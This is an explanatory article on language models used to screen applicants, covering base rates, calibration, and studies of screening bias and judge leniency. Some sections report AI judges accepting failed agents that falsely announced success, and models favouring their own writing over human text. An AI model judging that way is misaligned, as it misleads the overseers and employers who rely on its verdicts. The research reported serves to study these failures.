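# Language models as candidate screeners: the model's prior about who is qualified, the employer's real base rates, and how to correct the gap

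## What does a language model do when it screens applicants, and why does the base rate matter?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer the text it receives. It can assess an applicant from a job description and an application, and employers and selective programmes now use these assessments to decide who goes forward. A *screener* here means the model, its prompt (the written instructions that accompany each application) and the rule that turns the model's answer into a decision. Screeners usually come early in the *applicant funnel*, the sequence of hiring stages with the number of people who pass each one.

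Even without seeing an employer's hiring records, a language model tends to call a certain share of applicants qualified because of its training. That share may differ from the share of the employer's applicants who are actually qualified. When it does, a screener that looks accurate can produce a shortlist made up mostly of people who will not succeed.

### One screening run, from application to shortlist

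Purdue University's Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship, which places students in faculty-supervised research, received about 3,000 applications for 2026. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how the programme handled them and includes the full prompt and scoring guide.

The programme first applied fixed eligibility rules, without using a model. These included a grade average of at least 3.2, an interest in graduate school and a statement of purpose of at least 450 words. About 1,200 applicants remained, and their statements went to the model.

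Staff then wrote a rubric with six criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 18. The criteria were motivation, initiative, understanding of the programme, fit with future plans, reflection on challenges, and problem solving. An older rubric, written for human graders, had used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm", which the model applied poorly, so staff replaced them with things a reader can check. Under initiative, for example, an applicant who mentions only coursework gets 0, and one who has sought opportunities outside the home institution gets 3.

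The prompt contained the rubric and the applicant's statement. It told the model to score each part and give a rationale that cited the statement and included both positive and negative points. As examples, the model also received sample statements the coordinator had scored, about three at each of three levels (high, medium and low). Staff then adjusted the prompt until the model's scores on these samples matched the coordinator's. Aggarwal and colleagues call this step calibration, but it only matches the model to one person's grading. Statistical calibration, explained below, requires scores to agree with what later happens to applicants.

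OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the 1,200 statements overnight, taking about 14 seconds each and costing $25 in total. The coordinator then reviewed the results in order of total score, checked the cited passages, and flagged promising applicants. This took about four hours, whereas recruiting and coordinating a team of human graders had taken weeks.

The model's ranking may have determined much of the selection, although the model formally shortlisted nobody, as Aggarwal and colleagues stress. Four hours for 1,200 people averages 12 seconds each, and the coordinator started at the top, so an applicant near the bottom of the list probably got very little human attention. Other screeners make the selection explicit with a *cutoff*, a score below which nobody goes forward, or with a prompt that asks for a yes or a no.

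The choice of model also mattered, mostly for weaker applicants. The programme ran three OpenAI models on the same statements. When GPT-5.2 gave a statement 13 points or more, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about 2 points on average. When it gave fewer than 10, the average gap was 4 points or more, and the older GPT-4o tended to be more lenient or less consistent. With a fixed cutoff in the middle of the scale, switching models could therefore have changed how many of the same applicants passed.

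The Purdue team did not formally compare the workflow with human graders, audit it for fairness, or follow applicants into the summer to see whether high scorers did better research. Their account shows that the workflow is fast and cheap, but not whether it finds the right people. Testing that would first require defining who the right people are.

### What counts as success, and how to count it

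The *outcome label* is the result a screener is meant to predict. At Purdue it could be a flag from the coordinator, a place in the programme, or a good research project at the end of the summer. A screener can predict one of these well and another badly. In the examples below, "qualified" means having the outcome label the employer has chosen.

Once the label is fixed, the *base rate* is the share of an applicant pool that has it. The *selection rate* is the share of applicants the screener passes. An employer can change the selection rate by moving the cutoff, but this doesn't change the base rate, which depends on who applied.

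*Precision* is the share of passed applicants who succeed. *Recall* is the share of applicants who would succeed that the screener passes. Passing everyone gives perfect recall, and precision then equals the base rate. A very strict cutoff usually passes a small group who mostly succeed, but rejects many others who would have succeeded.

### Bayes' rule and a pool of 1,000 applicants

Suppose a screener passes 90% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones. Whether someone who passes is probably qualified depends on the base rate.

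Bayes' rule gives the connection. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of University of Minnesota slides on diagnostic tests, writes the probability of a condition after a positive test as

P(condition | positive) = P(positive | condition) × P(condition) / P(positive)

where the vertical bar means "given". For hiring, read "qualified" for the condition and "passed" for the positive test. Writing the same equation for unqualified applicants and dividing one by the other removes P(passed), which appears in both. What remains is the odds form:

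odds of being qualified after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Odds are the number of qualified people for each unqualified one. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as common a verdict is among qualified people as among unqualified ones. For this screener's "pass", it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3.

Now let 50 of 1,000 applicants be qualified. The odds before screening are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. If 400 of the 1,000 are qualified, the odds start at 2 to 3 and end at 2 to 1, or 66.7%. The head count gives the same answers:

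| | 50 of 1,000 qualified | 400 of 1,000 qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants passed | 45 | 360 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 285 | 180 |
| Total passed | 330 | 540 |
| Precision | 13.6% | 66.7% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 5 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 710 | 780 |
| Correct decisions if everyone is rejected | 950 | 600 |

The screener is the same in both columns. In the first pool, roughly six of every seven people it passes are unqualified, because 30% of the 950 unqualified applicants is much more than 90% of the 50 qualified ones. Rejections become less trustworthy as the base rate rises: a rejected applicant has less than a 1% chance of being qualified in the first pool and nearly a 9% chance in the second.

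At a base rate of 5%, the screener needs a likelihood ratio of 19 for half of the applicants it passes to be qualified. If its recall stays at 90%, it must pass fewer than 5% of unqualified applicants, down from 30%.

The calculation assumes that qualified and unqualified applicants each look the same in both pools and that only their proportions differ. Statisticians call this *label shift*. Base rates do vary greatly between jobs and between hiring stages, but the applicants may differ in other ways too.

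People trained to interpret tests also make this mistake. The 2026 study *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates, to varying degrees, when answering clinical scenarios. In one scenario, which is close to the first column above, a wrist fracture has a prior probability of 5%, and the scan detects 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of unbroken wrists. After a positive scan, the probability of a fracture is only about 15%.

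### Calibration and discrimination

Many screeners return a score or a probability instead of a verdict, and such numbers can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Discrimination*, in the statistical rather than the legal sense, is how well the scores rank successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a screener is well calibrated, about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% chance of success will succeed.

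Good ranking and calibration don't imply each other. Halving every probability leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes a calibrated screener miscalibrated. A screener that gives every applicant in the first pool, where 5% are qualified, a 5% chance is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it can't help the employer choose among them.

The base rate affects whether a screener's stated probabilities are calibrated. The screener in the example has an AUC of 0.80 in both pools, because AUC depends on how qualified and unqualified applicants score, not on how many there are of each. Suppose it is perfectly calibrated for the second pool, where it gives 66.7% to everyone it passes and 8.7% to everyone it rejects. In the first pool, the same probabilities add up to about 278 expected successes, when the true figure is 50. They have the second pool's base rate of 40% built into them. This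 is the screener's *implicit prior*, the share of applicants it treats as qualified before any correction. With a real model nobody can look this figure up, and the average stated probability over a pool is only a rough estimate, because each probability already reflects what the model found in the application. In the first pool the average is 28%, since most applicants there are rejected and get the low number. An employer who knows the true base rate can correct the probabilities by arithmetic if the pools differ only in their share of qualified applicants, but the calculation has to start from the 40%, not the 28%. Such a correction cannot fix a screener that is poor at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

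How much a wrong prior hurts depends on the decision rule. If an employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, only the ranking matters, so probabilities that are all too high by the same factor don't change who gets an interview. But if the employer interviews everyone the model labels qualified, or everyone above 50%, the number of interviews depends on the model's prior. Purdue's coordinator was closer to the first case, although someone still had to decide how far down the list to keep flagging people.

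### What personnel psychology already knew

In the 1930s, employment tests typically correlated with later success at between .20 and .50. This correlation, r, is the test's *validity*. A customary formula, 1 − √(1 − r²), converted these validities into an "efficiency" of 2% to 13%, and many people concluded that the tests were hardly worth giving. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell, who worked at the manufacturer Western Electric, replied in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939) that it was more practical for an employer to ask what share of the people selected would turn out satisfactory.

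They showed that how much a test improves hiring depends on the base rate and the selection rate as well as on validity, and they published tables covering all three. In their main example, half of current employees are satisfactory, the employer takes the best 30% of applicants, and the test has a validity of .50. Then 74% of those chosen will be satisfactory, compared with 50% without the test. If the employer takes only the best 10%, 84% will be. That is a large gain for a test whose supposed efficiency was 13%.

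The same tables also show how far the gain shrinks when good applicants are rare. These are the shares satisfactory among those selected when the employer takes the best 30%:

| Base rate | Validity 0 | Validity .30 | Validity .50 | Validity .70 | Validity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 48% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 54% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
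| 50% | 50% | 64% | 74% | 85% | 100% |

At a base rate of 5%, even a perfect test yields a group that is only 17% satisfactory (the top right-hand figure), because the employer is filling 30 places for every 5 good applicants. The first pool of 1,000 has the same problem. A screener that passes 330 people when only 50 are qualified cannot exceed a precision of 15.2%, and the one in the example already reaches 13.6%. The cutoff is far too loose for that pool, and better ranking would barely help until the employer tightens it.

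A stricter cutoff raises precision but misses more qualified applicants. With a base rate of 5% and a validity of .70, well above what Taylor and Russell considered usual, selecting the top-scoring 5% of applicants instead of the top 30% raises precision from 15% to 39% but lowers recall from about 90% to 39%.

The tables assume that test scores and job performance follow a joint normal distribution, and that applicants resemble current employees, from whom the base rate is estimated. The second assumption looks doubtful wherever those employees were themselves selected, and an employer who estimates the base rate from them will then probably set it too high.

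Sixteen years later, Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen (1955) proposed in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a clinical test should, at minimum, produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 95% of patients do not have a condition, saying "no" to everyone is right 95% of the time, so a test has to be right more often than that. For most published tests, nobody could check this because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, authors almost never reported base rates. They also noticed that clinicians tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later tested this tendency experimentally. In hiring, the equivalent mistake is to hear that a screener passes 90% of good applicants and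 conclude that 90% of those it passes are good.

A real test failed the standard in military data from 1954, which Revelle (2025) presents in *Psychology 405*, a lecture course on psychometric theory. The test was meant to predict which inductees would later receive a psychiatric diagnosis. It caught 49 of the 89 men who did and wrongly flagged 79 of the 415 who did not. Its likelihood ratio was about 2.9, almost the same as the hypothetical screener's above. It classified about 76% of the men correctly, whereas calling all of them healthy would have been correct for about 82%.

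At a base rate of 5%, the screener in the 1,000-applicant example fails in the same way. It makes 710 correct decisions, while rejecting everyone would make 950. The screener is more accurate than both rejecting everyone and accepting everyone only when the base rate is between 25% and 87.5%.

An employer should not take that range too literally, because counting correct decisions treats a wasted interview and a lost good hire as equally bad, and a firm that rejects everyone fills no jobs. At a base rate of 5%, the screener still cuts 1,000 applications to 330 while losing only 5 of the 50 qualified people, which may be well worth $25 of computing. It becomes harmful when somebody takes "passed" to mean "probably qualified" and stops checking.

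## Where does a model's idea of a qualified candidate come from?

A model's "prior" about applicants can mean three things. It can be the share of applicants the model treats as good enough, which is the implicit prior defined above. It can be the traits the model counts as merit and how heavily it weighs each one. Or it can be the associations the model learned in training between a job and certain groups of people or styles of writing. A model can have one of these right and the others wrong, and the remedies differ.

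### A rate and a set of criteria in one model

Researchers at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, measured a model's rate and its criteria in the same experiment. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers and 16 project briefs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored all 172,800 pairings. The score was a probability of being hired on a ten-point scale, so 6.5 stands for 65%. Because each attribute varied independently of the others, a simple regression could show how many points each one was worth. These are the largest effects for each attribute, compared with a man with a European name who fits the brief in every way:

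| Difference from the ideal profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience, when the brief asks for five | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.19 |
| Substantially different technical skills | −0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the brief's | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work, when the brief is on-site | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European female first name | +0.002 |
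| Arabic male first name | +0.001 |

The two name effects are too small to distinguish from zero. A weighted sum of the attributes accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, so these weights almost fully describe what the model counts as a good freelancer. Some of the weights are debatable. For example, the model gave lower scores to people who charged less than the client offered, although the briefs did not include that criterion. It sometimes explained that a low rate may indicate limited experience.

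The average score was 6.5, although a third of the profiles had one year of experience instead of five. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that they designed every profile to be at least minimally relevant, which keeps scores up. They had no hiring outcomes, and an artificial pool has no true base rate. Still, a client with one project usually hires one person, so an average of 6.5 cannot literally mean a 65% chance of being hired in a sizeable pool. The score looks more like a rating of fit, although the prompt labels it a probability.

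If the client lowers all scores together until the average matches the share of freelancers who really get hired, the ranking stays the same. A developer who is ideal except for having no history on the platform loses 1.19 points, while one who is ideal except for having the wrong skills loses 0.69, so the one with the wrong skills still scores half a point higher. If newcomers do good work, the client has to change the weights, for instance by writing a different rubric, hiding platform history from the model, or fitting new weights to outcome data.

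Better criteria don't correct a wrong rate either. A wrong rate makes the model poorly calibrated, while wrong criteria mostly weaken its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell qualified candidates from unqualified ones. Wrong associations can harm both, and they may be harder for an employer to remove because the cues that trigger them are often spread through an application's wording.

### What general text can teach

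A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of text. Public writing about careers is largely profiles of people in work, success stories and job advertisements, while rejected applications mostly stay in employers' files. The training text would therefore describe many people who succeeded and few people with similar backgrounds who failed. From this text, a model could learn how common a trait is among successful people without learning how often people with that trait succeed. Meehl and Rosen found clinicians confusing these two probabilities. Job advertisements would add another distortion because they describe the applicant an employer hopes for.

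This account is plausible, but it is an inference, because none of the studies in this section counted rejected and successful applications in a training collection. Even the résumés that researchers use for testing tend to lack outcomes. For an experiment described below, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, uses a popular public collection of 2,484 real résumés, which is sorted by occupation but does not record who got a job.

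There is better evidence on how much of a model's behaviour is already present after this first stage. Some developers publish both a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, which has been trained further on chosen examples and human preferences so that it follows requests. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten such pairs in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They generated résumés for 177 American occupations, drawing education, experience, skills and grades from labour-market data, and had each model make 70,800 choices between two candidates.

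The base models' choices were almost unrelated to qualifications. McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure of fit where 0 means no relationship, was about 0 for the base models and 0.29 for the instruction-tuned models. Within the matched pairs, later training raised the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%.

Even so, general text may teach a model something about merit. A base model may have learned that a nurse needs a nursing qualification and still answer "1" or "2" almost at random, because it wasn't trained to follow instructions. The safer reading is that a screener's criteria take effect only with later training, wherever they come from. The experiment also doesn't show what share of candidates a model would rate as qualified, because the model only had to choose between two people, not judge whether either was good enough.

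### What later training does to probabilities

The most useful comparison of base and instruction-tuned models for understanding how common they assume qualified candidates are comes from a study that isn't about hiring. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 models short descriptions of people from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and asked about outcomes such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. People with the same age, schooling and job earn different amounts, so a good model should often give a middling probability. The same is true for applicants, since two people with equivalent résumés can perform very differently.

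Cruz and colleagues first posed the question as multiple choice and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. These probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Base models overstated the uncertainty, giving probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions. Instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and their probabilities clustered towards 0% or 100% whether or not the outcome was predictable.

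If a base model's error carried over to hiring, its implicit prior would be too high wherever few applicants succeed, because 50% is far above a base rate of 5%. Unlike a wrong rate, overconfidence makes high probabilities too high and low ones too low, so shifting every applicant's probability in the same direction cannot correct it.

When Cruz and colleagues instead asked the instruction-tuned models to state a numerical probability, calibration improved considerably but ranking got slightly worse. An employer who reads probabilities off a yes-or-no answer can therefore get a different implicit prior from one who asks the same model for a percentage. Their prompts also specified which population each person came from (US residents in 2018), because one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once. If a screening prompt doesn't say who tends to apply, the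 model has to fill that in from its training.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap between ranking and scoring also appears in newer ones, on a different task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had models grade recordings of AI agents doing tasks on computers and phones for efficiency and faithfulness. The models ranked the recordings better than they graded them, and on faithfulness they gave the top mark almost regardless of what the agent had done. Their ranking wasn't strong either, with an AUC of 0.67 for the best model.

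### Lenient and strict judges

A tendency to give the top mark is one form of *leniency*, which means accepting work that isn't good enough. In a screener, leniency would raise the share of applicants who pass.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Models wrote the feedback, human experts marked the feedback from six of them as valid or invalid, and all 14 models then judged it. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

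The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time, so the first judge fails Meehl and Rosen's standard. Its "valid" verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.28 (the 96% of valid items it accepts divided by the 75% of invalid items it accepts). In the pool where 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, a screener with the same rates would pass about 760 people, of whom 6.3% would be qualified, compared with 5% of all applicants.

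Jain and colleagues tested one task, and left open whether the result carries over to others. The main experiment in *OSReward* suggests that it partly does, though models differ a good deal. Sun and colleagues collected 1,019 recordings of agents at work, had people decide which had completed their task (43% had), and asked 27 models for a verdict on each. Six of them show the range. The last column follows from the other two and the share of real successes:

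| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | All recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 13% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 12% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 74% |

Most of the 27 models were lenient, and wrongly accepted recordings outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were strict. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the most accurate and close to balanced. So an employer can't assume that a model will pass too many people. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 would cut the share of these recordings accepted from 59% to 36%. Purdue's staff also found GPT-5.2 stricter than GPT-4o on their applicants' statements.

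The judges diverged most on doubtful cases, which in candidate screening include applicants near a cutoff. On 284 recordings chosen for difficulty, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on, GPT-5.2 accepted only 30% of the real successes, while GPT-4o accepted 83% of the failures.

It is less clear why so many judges are lenient. Sun and colleagues traced part of the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's written account of its actions and reasoning. Removing that account changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Judges therefore often passed a failed agent that ended by announcing success. An application is also the candidate's own account, usually backed by less evidence than a screenshot provides, so a similar weakness in hiring would not be surprising, though nobody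 has shown it there with this method.

This leniency may well come from later training, which rewards answers that people like, and people may like agreeable answers. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues compared the same model before and after that training, so this is a guess. Training can also reduce leniency. Sun and colleagues trained an open model on about 100,000 judgments, with a second stage aimed at false claims of success. The trained model accepted 85% of successes and 14% of failures.

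### Groups that a model associates with a job

Associations can change who passes without changing the rate. The clearest recent case is *Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, randomly assigning the candidate's gender in the prompt. Models then scored the candidates and suggested salaries. Averaged over all occupations, men's and women's scores were nearly equal.

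The average combined two opposite gaps. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than men where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. The six models, each from a different developer, included OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

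A gap of 2.7% matters when employers apply a cutoff rather than only reading the scores, because a cutoff turns small differences among similar candidates into a yes or a no. In the researchers' simulation of first-round screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thought that gaps cancelling each other out might explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. An audit that pools all of an employer's vacancies could miss both gaps.

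The association affected both how models scored résumés and how they wrote them. Models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the résumés they wrote for women more often stressed friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a separate program could still identify the assigned gender from the wording 81% of the time. Deleting the name from an application would therefore leave much of the information about gender in place, at least when a model has written the text. Giving the models more detail about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring, and telling the models to be neutral changed little.

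The experiment was conducted in English with artificial candidates, not in a real hiring process, and used the American labour market as its reference. The pattern was not uniform. When a first name signalled gender, five of the six models still suggested less favourable salaries for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite.

A model's idea of a qualified candidate probably doesn't come only from copying the labour market as described in text. Wang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on résumés that stated gender, race and disability outright. The models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In past experiments with real employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White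 applicants. If the models had merely copied employers, they would have favoured White candidates too.

Most of these effects came from later training, which in the matched pairs increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and made the penalty for disability 152% larger. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose data are fully public. Among 110,295 examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% race and 5.8% gender. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the behaviour, but it is a correlation across three groups in one data set. Retraining the model with a different balance of examples would be a much stronger test.

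One study found an average gap near zero for women, but Wang and colleagues found a 13% advantage. The studies share only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used different tasks. Wang and colleagues had models choose between two candidates, while the other study had them score candidates. The task format may matter. At Malt, gender and ethnicity had almost no average effect when Gemini scored profiles one at a time, but sociodemographic traits had more effect when it ranked profiles side by side. The result of testing a screener in one format may therefore not hold in the other.

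### Prose that sounds like a model

Models also associate merit with a particular writing style. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 of the résumés mentioned above, all written before language models were common, and had nine models each write a new version of the opening summary, which had a median length of 50 words. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

Most models overwhelmingly chose their own summaries over the human-written ones. After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, such as length, vocabulary and tone, the reported bias for the larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. Bias here is the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the human text, so a bias of 82% means the model picked its own version 91% of the time. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, showed no preference for its own text. When models polished the human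 summary instead of writing a new one, the preference weakened but persisted in most of them. Models also preferred their own version in cases where human readers had judged the person's version to be better.

Some of what is called "self-preference" may be a taste for a certain kind of text that models share. When Xu and colleagues had three models compare their own summaries with one another's, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, Llama 3.3 70B leaned slightly the same way, and DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to both of the others'. With human judgments of quality as the benchmark, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant.

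A more serious objection to applying the result to hiring is that the judges saw only the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a job description. Because both summaries described the same person, the judges had little besides style to go on. Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, in which five people each appeared twice, once with each version, and competed for four places. The model-written versions had an advantage of 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the occupation. But here too, each person competed against a copy with the same qualifications. In a real pool, differences in experience and skills would probably outweigh much of the effect, but the experiment did not measure how much.

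The objection is weaker when the screener's input is mostly prose, as with Purdue's statements of purpose. If applicants to such a programme increasingly draft their statements with a model, a screener with this preference would give higher scores each year, and more people would pass a fixed cutoff even if the applicants were no better.

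## What is the base rate of a real applicant pool, and why does it move?

To tell whether a model's implicit prior is wrong, an employer needs a true rate to compare it with. Hiring records usually contain several rates, and the highest can be more than ten times the lowest for the same pool. Some depend more on the number of vacancies than on the applicants.

### One applicant pool, several base rates

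MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places people with mentors to do AI safety research. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the funnel for its summer 2026 cohort, which drew 2,203 applicants:

| Outcome label | Applicants | Share of all applicants | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% | A language model applying a minimum bar |
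| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | Rubrics graded by a language model, with a cutoff |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% | Mentors |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | Mentors' rankings and the number of places |

Any of these could serve as the base rate. A model's estimate that 30% of the applicants are qualified would be far too high if "qualified" meant getting an offer, and a little low if it meant reaching the third stage.

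The 90.4% and 36.5% figures are selection rates produced by language models and their cutoffs, so MATS can't use them to check whether those models were too lenient. The later labels come from the mentors, who would have to work with the people they chose. MATS (2026) uses "ranked by at least one mentor" as the main outcome in its analysis.

The base rate also depends on the stage at which the screener is used. Offers went to 5.7% of all applicants, 15.7% of those who reached the third stage, and two thirds of those whom a mentor ranked. It depends on what the screener is asked to judge, too. Third-stage applicants chose which mentors to apply to, and MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that some chose one or two and others more than 20. A screener that judges whether a person suits a particular mentor therefore has a lower base rate than one that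 judges whether any mentor would want them.

None of these labels measures how well people do the work. In four earlier cohorts, mentors rated roughly 25% to 35% of fellows as high quality. If that rate holds for the 2026 fellows, 30 to 45 of them will earn the rating, at most 2% of applicants. Nobody will know how many of the 2,077 applicants who did not become fellows would have earned it.

### When the number of places sets the rate

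MATS had planned for 120 fellows. Mentors ranked 189 people, and 63 of them went onto a waitlist. With more places, some of those 63 would have counted as successes without being any better. The offer rate also falls when more people apply. One earlier cohort drew 878 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and 120 places would have covered 13.7% of them, compared with 5.4% of the 2026 pool.

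So applicants who weren't selected may still have been qualified. If every ranked applicant was qualified, then at least 8.6% of the 2026 applicants were qualified. The true share could be much higher, partly because the language-model screen and the rubric cutoff removed 1,399 applicants before any mentor reviewed them.

An experiment at micro1, a recruitment platform that sells AI interviews, shows how interview capacity affects the shortlisting rate. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at micro1, randomly split 34,493 applicants for one junior software job into a group of 8,957, which went straight to recruiters, and a group of 25,536, which was first invited to an AI interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group because hiring managers had time to interview only that many. The shortlisting rate was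 therefore 0.39% in the first group and 0.14% in the second, although random assignment had made the groups alike when they applied. In both groups, more than 35 people had a perfect résumé score, so a perfect score couldn't guarantee a place on the shortlist.

An employer that makes an offer to everyone above a fixed standard avoids this problem, but its rate still depends on how it assesses people. PSG Global Solutions recruits for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 of its applicants, in which some were randomly assigned to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent. In both groups, human recruiters decided whether each applicant was good enough. They made offers to 8.70% of the applicants interviewed by a person and 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI. Changing the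 interviewer from a person to an AI therefore raised the base rate of offers by 12% in otherwise equivalent pools.

### Funnels at ordinary employers

Academic studies that use company data cover few firms, but their counts are precisely defined. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examines 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between 2016 and 2019. Of these, 5.4% led to an interview, 1.1% to an offer and 0.6% to a hire. Only about half of the offers led to a hire, so a screener trained to predict "hired" would partly predict who accepts an offer.

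Some of the 94.6% of applicants who got no interview were probably at least as good as those who got one. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters invited more people than others. If the strict recruiters had been removing the weakest candidates, the people they invited should have been hired more often than those the lenient recruiters invited. Li and colleagues found that they weren't, which suggests that the extra people the lenient recruiters invited were about as employable as the rest.

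Base rates are much higher after hiring because the pool contains only people who passed selection. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, followed 8,119 new workers at three large employers in Mexico. The share who stayed longer than 90 days was 35.8% at a consumer goods company, 66.1% at a coffee chain and 41.2% at a retail chain. All the workers had taken the same 42-question psychometric test, which the researchers used to build a separate retention model for each firm. Each model ranked its own firm's workers well, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91. But when two firms' models ranked the same applicants, their rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations slightly below zero. An employer in this market couldn't have used another firm's base rate or retention model in place of its own.

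Software companies have far more data, but also a commercial interest in what the data show. Ashby sells AI review of applications and a tool for detecting fraudulent ones, so evidence that recruiters are overwhelmed helps its sales. Its customers are also not a random sample of employers. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analyses 109 million applications to Ashby's customers. These customers received 121 applications per hire in early 2021, 319 at the peak in late 2024 and 291 in early 2026. The share of applications that led to a hire therefore fell from 0.8% in early 2021 to 0.3% in early 2026.

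Applicants became less likely to get an interview, but interviewees became more likely to get an offer. About 7% to 8% of applications led to an interview in 2021, compared with 3.6% for technical jobs and 4.7% for business jobs in early 2026. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the share of interviewees who got an offer rose from 3.9% to 7.3% for technical jobs and from 5% to 10.4% for business jobs. An employer that used the trend at one stage to update its screener's prior for another could easily have moved that prior in the wrong direction.

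### Open applications, referrals and sourced candidates

Most applicants answer an advertisement. Others come through an employee's recommendation (a *referral*) or through *sourcing*, where a recruiter approaches someone who hasn't applied. The base rates for these channels differ so much that their average describes none of them well.

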